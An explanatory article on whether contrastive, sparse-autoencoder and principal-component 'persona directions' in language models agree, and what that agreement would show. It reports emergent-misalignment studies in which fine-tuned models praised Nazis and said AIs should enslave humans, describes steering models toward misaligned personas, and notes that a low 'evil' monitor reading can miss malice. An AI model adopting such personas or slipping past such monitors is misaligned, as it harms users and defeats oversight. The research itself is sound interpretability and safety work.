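# Do contrastive, sparse-autoencoder and principal-component persona directions agree, and would agreement show that they are real?

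## Persona directions and the question of whether they are real

A persona direction is a direction in the space of a large language model's internal states that researchers take to correspond to a character or character trait, such as malice, flattery or the manner of a helpful assistant. Researchers find such directions in three ways. They compute a contrastive direction by subtracting the model's average internal state under one kind of prompt from its average under the opposite kind. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild internal states from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, then look for an entry that corresponds to the trait. Or they record the model's internal states as it plays many roles and compute the principal components (PCs), the directions along which those states vary most. Adding a persona direction to the model's internal state while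 it generates text can change the character it writes in.

Measurements can partly settle whether the three methods find the same thing. It is harder to say what their agreement would prove. Philosophers of science have long debated the more general question of how far agreement between independent methods supports the reality of what they detect.

### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. A list of *n* numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in *n*-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers call this space activation space, and in the models relevant here it has several thousand dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts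 the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that when a direction in activation space corresponds to a property, the point where a perpendicular from the activation meets that direction gives the property's strength for the current token.

The best-known evidence that a direction can stand for a property concerns single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 study of language models in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Adding roughly the same vector therefore takes either male word to its female counterpart. The networks' structure gives a reason to expect this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that a typical layer is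 a linear function followed by a non-linearity. The linear function computes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, and each sum measures how far the activation extends along one direction. If a property lies along a direction, the next layer can detect it in one step.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties of their input as directions. The strong form, that they represent every property this way, has known counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that they represent some properties this way, is safe to accept, but it doesn't establish whether malice or helpfulness is one of them.

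Whether researchers find a direction for a property also depends on how they describe the property. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The experimenters trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property along a direction, on the model's activations. Probes for black against white pieces were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. The activations held the state of the board in both cases, but only the "my piece" against "your piece" description matched a direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the property and set of test data. An "evil direction" is likewise specific to one model, one layer and the definition of evil used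 to find it.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths so that only direction affects the result. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Its square gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so at a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees, about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. But random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so even a modest cosine can be well above chance.

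### Characters and the default assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model can predict a novel, a forum quarrel or a politician's speech well only if its text fits the person speaking, so it learns to produce many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call these characters personas and compare the model to an author. In post-training, developers then adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant replies the way they want. On this account, a user mostly deals with the Assistant, which is one of the model's many characters, and the Assistant's traits need not be traits of the model. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

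Measurements fit this picture. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from three openly available models while each played up to 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and placed the default Assistant among the roles on a scale from 0 to 1 along each of the leading PCs. The Assistant was within 0.03 of one end on the first PC, but at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine.

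Researchers do not all use the word "persona" in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin reserve it for a lasting profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts and makes sense as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. By this definition, a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. Other researchers apply the word to a single trait, or to any role that a prompt can elicit, so two teams that both report a "persona direction" may have been looking for different kinds of thing.

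### Steering

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* is the direction, the later layers receive *h* + α*v* instead of *h*. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along *v* or against it. Lu and colleagues steered with the Assistant Axis, the contrastive direction from the average played role to the default Assistant. In one test, they instructed Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, a large language model. After a push away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. After a harder push, it introduced itself as "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code.

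The standard causal test in this field is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations and checking how the output changes. A direction that separates kind replies from cruel ones might only reflect a by-product of the difference, but if adding it turns kind replies cruel, it has some influence on the output. The test is rough. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can drift from layer to layer, and the effect of stronger steering can level off. Steering too strongly also ruins the text, so researchers have to tune the strength for each direction before they can compare two of them.

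### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on persona directions comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security hole without mentioning it. On questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including praise of Nazi ideology and the opinion that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code.

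The persona explanation is that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and people who slip security holes into a customer's code tend to be bad in other ways too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) linked this to a latent (one entry in an SAE's dictionary) that was more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, which they named "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o along the latent's direction produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed them.

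It is still unclear how uniform misalignment from fine-tuning is. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this area, fine-tuning on harmless data about unusual tastes produced misalignment rates of 4.5 and 5.9 percent, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the training examples were malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. Researchers who look for a single misalignment direction are assuming that misalignment is more uniform than this.

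### What a successful direction could be

A direction that steers behaviour as its discoverers hoped could be a variable that the model uses, meaning that the model's own computation sets a value along the direction and later layers depend on that value. Beckmann and Butlin defend this kind of view. They argue that training on insecure code cannot plausibly teach a model new opinions about politics and dinner guests, so the pathways that produce those answers must already exist in the model, and a persona direction controls which of them are active. A small fine-tuning adjustment to the weights can amount to adding a constant vector to every activation. If that vector points along the persona direction, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. Beckmann and Butlin also cite the finding that steering works in a narrow band of middle layers and does almost nothing in late ones, which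 fits the idea that the direction acts before the model has determined how to respond.

The direction could also be one of many that steer the model equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make this argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small multiple α of a steering vector *v* to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector *w* has no effect on the output, so that *Jw* = 0, then *J*(*v* + *w*) = *Jv*, and *v* and *v* + *w* steer identically despite pointing in different directions. Any multiple of *w* also has no effect, so there are infinitely many such vectors. Observing the steered output therefore can't show which of them, if any, the model's own computation uses.

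The direction could also be an artifact of the prompts. If the prompts for an evil character also produce longer and more theatrical replies, the difference between the averages will reflect length and theatricality as well as evil. Steering does not reveal this, because the mixed direction still makes the output more evil. A similar problem has misled researchers on emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters equalized the lengths of the training responses.

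The difference hardly matters for some purposes. Lu and colleagues stopped activations from falling below a floor along the Assistant Axis and cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of ability. Any direction that reliably changes the behaviour would do for that. The difference matters more for monitoring. An overseer who takes a low reading along the "evil" direction as a sign of safety assumes that the model uses that direction whenever it produces malice. If the model can produce malice in other ways, the reading can stay low while its behaviour becomes malicious.

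Agreement between methods could help to decide whether persona directions are real, because something that several independent methods detect is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them. Philosophers call this argument robustness. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives the example of a table, which people take to be real because the edges they see roughly coincide with the edges they touch, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. The argument fails when the methods share a source of error, and Wimsatt warns that robustness is illusory when people wrongly assume the methods are independent.

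### Three claims about agreement

Researchers who say that two methods agree may mean that the methods return the same direction, which cosine similarity tests. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant Axis with the first PC of their role recordings and found a cosine above 0.60 at every layer of all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. These values are far from chance, but they allow an angle of up to 45 degrees between the two directions at the middle layer and a larger one at other layers.

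They may instead mean that the methods return directions with the same effects. Lu and colleagues also found that the Assistant Axis worked as well as the first PC in their interventions. Identical directions have identical effects when applied at the same layer and strength, but different directions can have the same effects too. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted a contrastive direction and a first PC from the same prompt pairs, for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet in every case steering with either one produced almost the same average trait score, with a difference of less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two directions that barely affect the trait will also produce similar scores, so equal effects are evidence of agreement only if each direction moves the trait away from its unsteered level.

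The strongest claim is that the methods detect the same thing in the model, and neither of the other two claims implies it. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis and the first PC from largely the same recordings, so any oddity in those recordings could bias both directions in the same way. Directions with equal effects might also produce them through different mechanisms. Conversely, methods can detect the same thing and still return different directions. If a model arranged a trait on a circle, as it does the days of the week, the trait would span a plane, and two sound methods could return different directions within it.

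A reader can test whether the methods agree by comparing the cosine similarity between their directions with the similarity expected by chance and with how closely each method reproduces its own direction on fresh data. A separate test would show whether the directions have the same effects. The reader would also need to look for shared prompts, recorded activations or assumptions, because agreement is evidence of one real thing only to the extent that these could not have produced it on their own.

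## Three ways to extract a persona direction

All three methods compute a direction from recorded activations. They differ in which activations they use and what kind of pattern they extract, and the cosine similarity between two directions is hard to interpret without knowing both for each one.

### Contrastive directions

Chen and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and later researchers have followed it with small changes. The researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts (instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts), with one prompt to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. Lu and colleagues used this procedure for 240 traits and published their template. In its example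 for "impolite", one instruction calls for harsh language without softening, and the other calls for respect even when the model gives its true opinion. Under the template, the same language model also writes the questions and the rubric for scoring the answers, so an error in its interpretation of a trait can affect the instructions, the questions and the rubric.

The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts, so the questions' subject matter should largely cancel in the subtraction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) elicited evil with questions such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives taking the cash and returning the empty wallet as an evil answer to the same question. The second paper combined 20 questions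 with five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 responses per persona.

A judge, usually another language model, scores the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard those that fail. *Persona Matters* (2026) required each response to score at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracted a direction for altruism, kept a pair of responses only if the positive one scored at least 50 and the negative one below 50. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more. A pair with scores of 55 and 45 would pass the rule in *Persona Vectors in Games* but would not count towards Lu and colleagues' ten, so two directions with the same name can come from contrasts of quite different strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider some filter essential, especially for a barely trained model, whose responses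 are often incoherent or fail to show the trait.

Let *a*(*x*) be the average activation over the tokens of response *x* at the chosen layer. Let S⁺ be the set of remaining responses that show the trait, and S⁻ the set of remaining responses that do not. The contrastive direction is the difference between the two means:

v = mean of a(x) over S⁺ − mean of a(x) over S⁻

*Persona Vectors in Games* has a paired version, which subtracts the negative response's activation from the positive one's within each pair and averages the differences. The two formulas give the same vector if the filter keeps both responses to every question, but not if it removes responses unevenly. Suppose a model agrees to be evil about money but refuses to be evil about children. S⁺ will then contain more talk of money than S⁻, so part of the difference will reflect the topic of money. Pairing avoids this because removing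 one response to a question also removes the other.

Researchers also choose which tokens to average over. *Persona Matters* computes one direction from all the prompt's tokens, one from the response's tokens and one from the prompt's last token, and uses the response version in its experiments. An average over the response reflects the words the model has already written as well as any disposition behind them, while the last prompt token comes before any of those words. For monitoring, researchers usually project the activation at the last prompt token onto a direction computed from responses, to predict how strongly the coming response will show the trait. This works only if the trait has a similar direction at the last prompt token and in the response.

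The choice of layer can make later tests less informative. In the textbook method, researchers compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that steers best. A direction chosen this way steers well partly because it was selected for steering. Lu and colleagues instead used the middle layer for most of their analyses, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose layer 16 or 20 based on earlier findings.

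Taking an average also assumes that the trait shifts activations in roughly the same direction whatever the question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil responses used to build their vectors into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose ego is under threat, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. The second and third kinds were rare, partly because of the questions. An "evil" direction is therefore an average over whichever kinds of evil the questions elicit. The form of the prompt seems to matter less. The same team extracted evil directions from a model without post-training, using dialogues, stories, and descriptions of a character called Alex. On average, steering with these directions raised the evil score by 9.9 to 12.8 points from a baseline of 1.6.

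The recipe fails when the model will not produce the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried it on 53 traits in two models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce evil responses whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so S⁺ was empty and there was no mean to compute. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model still brought out the trait in the original, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The failure therefore came from the model's refusal to write examples and did not show that the model lacked such a direction.

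### Sparse autoencoders

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, start from a standard SAE with two steps. For an activation *x*, an encoder computes a list *z* with one number per latent, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂* of the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets all four. Each column of *D* is the decoder vector of one latent, so *x̂* is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by how active its latent is, plus the offset *b*. Training minimizes the loss

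|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes activity in the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues therefore used the TopK activation function, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary and lets the researcher directly choose how many latents may be active per token. Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents were dead in some of Gao and colleagues' tests, but they reduced the share to 7 percent in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

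Accurate rebuilding does not prove that the latents correspond to anything in the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with no interesting structure could rebuild every activation perfectly, using one active latent per token, if its directions were scattered densely through the space. Real dictionaries leave something out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the rebuilt versions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. If part of a persona lies in what the SAE fails to rebuild, no latent will contain that part.

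Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, as it processed 136 billion tokens of ordinary training text. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active for any token. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o and to fine-tuned versions of it. This works only if an SAE trained on one version of a model still describes the others. They cite earlier evidence that it does, but caution that longer fine-tuning might require other tools.

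### From two million latents to ten

Training an SAE produces a dictionary, and a researcher still has to find the relevant entry. Wang and colleagues did this by "model diffing", a comparison of the same model's latents before and after fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. For each latent, they averaged its activity over all tokens outside the system prompt and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it.
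2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with the decoder vector of each candidate at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. They took the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths. For every latent, they used the greatest strength that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. Ten latents remained, and steering against these also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
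4. They interpreted the ten by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly, with help from another language model.

The latents' names come from the final step. The "toxic persona" latent ranked tenth and had the strongest effect on misalignment. Wang and colleagues linked six of the other nine to sarcasm, some only loosely.

The SAE was trained without any information about which texts were malicious, but this selection step relies on labels. The researchers picked the 44 prompts because they elicit a known behaviour, and a grader with a written definition of misalignment determined which latents were kept. The procedure therefore finds the latents, out of 2.1 million, that best reproduce a behaviour the researchers had already named.

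Wang and colleagues call this an unfair advantage. To test how much the ranking depended on it, they replaced the 44 prompts with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, while two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000. The most important latents can therefore reach the candidate list without the evaluation prompts. But the fine-tuning datasets were collections of insecure code and deliberately bad advice, so the ranking still used some knowledge of the behaviour. The researchers also did not try the steering step without a grader.

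Other teams have changed the latents they consider or the models they compare. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also includes as candidates the latents whose activity falls during fine-tuning, which a ranking by increase leaves out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied model diffing to four openly available models and found that the falling latents included some for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. They also compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, instead of with the original model. Latents for medical vocabulary, for example, become more active in both models, so they cancel out. This calculation closely resembles the contrastive one, but it compares two models instead of two prompts and uses latents instead of raw activations.

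Vetter and colleagues' results also suggest that finding effective latents depends heavily on human judgement. Most of the 200 latents with the largest shifts had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation. The researchers read short explanations of the latents and picked about 30 per model, giving priority to themes from earlier work, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), toxicity and sarcasm. About a fifth of these caused misalignment under steering, and a latent's rank by shift did not correlate with its effect. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. At its best coherent strength, the average random latent produced misalignment rates between 0.06 and 0.20 percent, compared with 2.22 to 4.63 percent for the hand-picked ones. The shift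 in activity reduced the number of latents to consider, but the researchers found the effective ones among them through the meaning of their explanations. They would probably not have tested a latent that controlled misalignment if its explanation seemed unrelated to misalignment.

### Principal components of role vectors

Principal component analysis needs a collection of vectors, and Lu and colleagues built theirs from roles. They worked with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 human and non-human characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and had Claude write five system prompts for each. They also generated 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each role's five prompts with all 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model.

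A judge sorted the responses into three classes. In "fully role-playing" responses, the model took on the character without mentioning that it was an AI. In "somewhat role-playing" responses, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The rest did not play the role, and Lu and colleagues discarded them. For each role, they averaged the activations over response tokens separately for the "fully" and "somewhat" classes, if the class had at least ten responses. The 275 roles yielded 448 role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, 463 for Qwen 3 32B and 377 for Llama 3.3 70B, because one role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

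They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and computed the principal components. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the role vectors and *r̄* is their mean, the first PC is the vector *u* of length 1 that maximizes

Σ ((rᵢ − r̄) · u)²

The second PC maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. A component's share of the variance is its sum divided by the total for all components. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and they conclude that the space of personas has fairly few dimensions. But this is the variance between averaged roles. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses by the Assistant, the persona components explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

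Principal components have two mathematical properties that personas need not have. They are always perpendicular to one another, so if two traits such as cruelty and arrogance have overlapping directions in the model, at most one of those directions can be a component. Their sign is also arbitrary, because *u* and −*u* give the same sum, so a researcher has to decide which end of a component to call positive before comparing it with another direction.

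Principal components come without names, so Lu and colleagues interpreted them by looking at which roles lay at each end. The first was fairly clear, with characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the reviewer and the consultant at the other. Their labels for the third differ between the three models, and each label has a question mark.

The results also depend on the list of roles, because the variance is measured across those roles. A list with many more villains would give more weight to whatever distinguishes villains. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. The judge's classes may matter as well, because they separate responses by whether the model still identifies as an AI. Including both "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role could itself spread the vectors along a line from character to Assistant. A second analysis suggests that this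 is not the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues also computed principal components from their 240 contrastive trait vectors, which had no such classes. The first component again ran between traits typical of the Assistant, such as conscientious and calm, and traits such as flippant and bitter.

For the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues also put the 240 questions to each model in its default character, with prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or with no system prompt, and computed

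Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the "fully role-playing" vectors

They recommend this direction over the first PC because the roles in another model might not vary most along a line towards the Assistant. The two directions were fairly close in all three models.

### What each method is built to find

A contrastive direction captures the difference the researcher named, along with anything else that differs between the two sets of responses. An SAE latent captures an activation pattern that recurs in a small share of text and may not matter for behaviour. A principal component captures a direction of large variance, which may not correspond to a single trait.

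An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, formality and malice. Half the roles have a formality of +3 and half have −3. One role in twenty is a villain with a malice of 4, the others have a malice of 0, and all the villains are formal. The variance is 9 along formality and only 0.76 along malice, so the first PC lies within about four degrees of pure formality. Subtracting the average of the other roles from the average villain gives a direction with roughly 3 units of formality and 4 of malice. Its cosine is about 0.8 with malice, but still about 0.67 with the first PC. A sizeable cosine between the two methods can therefore come from a side effect of the contrast, here the villains' formality, rather than from the trait the researcher had in mind.

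An SAE could reconstruct each of these activations with one active latent if its dictionary contained a formal direction, an informal direction and a formal-villain direction. The formal-villain direction would mix formality and malice in almost the same proportions as the contrastive direction. Separate latents for malice and formality would help only if the training text also contained informal villains.

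The table sets out what goes into each method and what comes out.

| | Contrastive direction | SAE latent | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Responses to the same questions under opposed prompts | Activations on a large body of text, then activations from models with different fine-tuning | Average activations for several hundred played roles |
| **Human choices** | Trait description, prompts, questions, score cut-off, tokens, layer | Dictionary size, number of active latents, layer, models to compare, evaluation prompts, steering strengths | List of roles, prompts, questions, classes of role-playing, tokens, layer |
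| **Use of labels** | The prompts define the two sides, and a judge filters the responses | None in training, but selection relies on prompts and a grader for a known behaviour, or on the meaning of explanations | A judge checks the role-playing, but the calculation ignores which role is which, and researchers name the components afterwards |
| **Output** | One direction per trait, pointing towards the trait | A large dictionary of directions, from which researchers select a few | A ranked set of perpendicular directions with arbitrary signs |

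## Measuring agreement: chance levels and the stability of each method

Whether a cosine of 0.4 between two persona directions is high depends on the cosine expected by chance and on how well each method reproduces its own direction.

### The cosine expected by chance

If every direction in a *d*-dimensional space is equally likely, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.014 for *d* = 5,120. The mean is 0 because positive and negative cosines are equally likely. Rotating the space until the fixed direction lies along the first axis changes no angles, and the cosine is then the first entry of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/*d*, which is the variance of the cosine. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*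 (2026) uses this baseline for three models and expresses each cosine as a number of standard deviations from chance.

By that standard, even small cosines can be far from chance. In 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.17 is 12 standard deviations from zero, yet only 3 percent of one vector's squared length lies along the other (0.17² ≈ 0.029). *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports cosines between −0.17 and 0.17 between steering vectors for roles such as a skeptic and a contrastive direction for sycophancy, so the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to that direction. The number of standard deviations measures only how surprising a cosine would be between random directions. It also depends on the size of the model, since a cosine of 0.17 would be only about 5 standard deviations from zero in 768 dimensions.

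### The best match among many

The chance level rises when a researcher searches an SAE's dictionary for the latent closest to a given direction. Among *n* random latents, the largest cosine is roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

This slightly overestimates the average for dictionaries of realistic size. With 18,000 random latents in 3,584 dimensions, the best match would reach about 0.07, or four standard deviations. A cosine of 0.17, close to the best match that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports for an evil direction, is well above that level. The correction grows slowly with dictionary size. In the same space, a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, the size Wang and colleagues used, would raise the chance level only to 0.08–0.09. Researchers need a similar correction if they report the best of many layers or the best of several principal components.

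Real latents are not spread evenly, so a fairer test keeps the dictionary's own geometry. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries from separate training runs, then rotated one of them at random. The rotation preserves every angle between that dictionary's latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of latents across the two dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.7, their threshold for a match.

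### Controls for uneven activations

The value 1/√*d* applies only if all directions are equally likely, which is far from true of real activations. In one model studied in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, two randomly chosen text activations from the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75, because activations share a large common component. Subtracting one mean from another removes that component, but what remains can still vary much more in some directions than others. If vectors vary equally in only *m* of the *d* dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines is 1/√*m*. For *m* = 50 that is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.17 would be unremarkable.

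Researchers therefore need controls that share the unevenness of real directions. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three:

- **Random directions in the whole space.** These preserve nothing except length.
- **Random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations.** These preserve the dominant directions of variation. Two of them have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.35.
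- **Directions with shuffled labels.** The researcher keeps all the pairs of responses but decides at random which response in each pair counts as positive.

If *dᵢ* is the difference within pair *i* and each *εᵢ* is +1 or −1 at random, the shuffled direction is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

Shuffling the labels within pairs keeps the prompts, the calculation and the uneven activations. It is meant to remove only the connection with the trait, but may not remove it completely. If every pair gives the same difference, the shuffled sum is a multiple of that difference, so after rescaling, the shuffled direction is exactly the real one or its opposite. The more consistent the pairs are, the closer the shuffled direction comes to one of these. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely the shuffled directions align with the real one.

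In their study of persona vectors through pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the real vectors with random and shuffled directions applied at the same layer and strength. They tested four traits at five stages of training, with three random draws of each kind of control. The real vectors changed the trait score three to ten times as much as the controls, whose effects stayed near zero. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score slightly, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a stricter control, using random directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. These also had close to zero effect on the target behaviour. Both results are good reason to think that contrastive directions have specific effects. But both studies judged the controls by steering, so they do not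 provide a chance level for cosines.

Shuffled labels can also produce high scores. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) re-examined published directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Researchers extract these directions by the same subtraction as persona directions and score them by how well they separate test prompts from ordinary requests at the best layer. Directions computed from shuffled labels reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. Taking the best of many layers raises any direction's score, and the two kinds of prompt differed so much in vocabulary and format that a simple word count could separate them almost perfectly.

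The chance level for similarity between directions can be several times higher when measured with a matched control than when calculated from theory. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how similarly three kinds of fine-tuning shifted a model's activations. The theoretical chance level was 0.014, but random weight changes of the same form gave a similarity of 0.11 after the same processing.

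When activations are spread unevenly, cosine similarity can miss a real relation as well as suggest a false one. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, recorded activations from three models playing 30 characters in long dialogues and tried to identify the character from each activation. A method that looked for the nearest activations by cosine scored between 0.56 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers scored between 0.73 and 0.97 on the same activations. Standard corrections for uneven spread, such as subtracting the mean, did not remove the difference. Restricting the activations to ten directions that the classifiers relied on raised the cosine method's scores by 0.10 to 0.14, while restricting them to the top ten principal components lowered the scores slightly. Those components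 were computed from individual activations, which also vary with the topic and wording of the dialogue. Lu and colleagues' components may capture personas better because they come from averages over many responses.

### Comparing sets of directions

Some methods return several directions for one trait, and comparing them one by one can be misleading. Two pairs of perpendicular arrows can span the same plane even though no arrow in one pair points the same way as an arrow in the other. For two subspaces of *k* dimensions each, a better measure is

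overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

where the *aᵢ* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the first subspace and the *bⱼ* do the same for the second. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it doesn't depend on which vectors the researcher picks to span each subspace. For *k* = 1 it is the squared cosine.

Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space overlap by *k*/*d* on average, or about 0.0008 for four dimensions out of 5,120. Nadaf found an overlap of 0.513 between persona subspaces extracted from different subject areas, which is 657 times chance but still corresponds to a typical angle of about 45 degrees. Chance overlap rises with *k*, reaching 0.6 when each subspace fills 60 percent of the dimensions, so a high overlap is informative only when *k* is small compared with *d*.

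### The self-agreement ceiling

If a method returns a different direction each time, even a perfect second method can't match all of its results. Let *r*₁ be the cosine between two directions that one method produces in separate runs, and let *r*₂ be the same for another method. Each result can be treated as an underlying direction plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the underlying directions, the expected cosine between the two methods is approximately

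c √(r₁r₂)

where *c* is the cosine between the two underlying directions. Since *c* is at most 1, the ceiling is √(*r*₁*r*₂). With self-agreement of 0.5 and 0.9, for example, the ceiling is 0.67, and an observed cosine of 0.60 would suggest that the underlying directions were nearly the same. Psychologists use the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests. It can overcorrect if the methods share errors, for instance because they use the same recordings.

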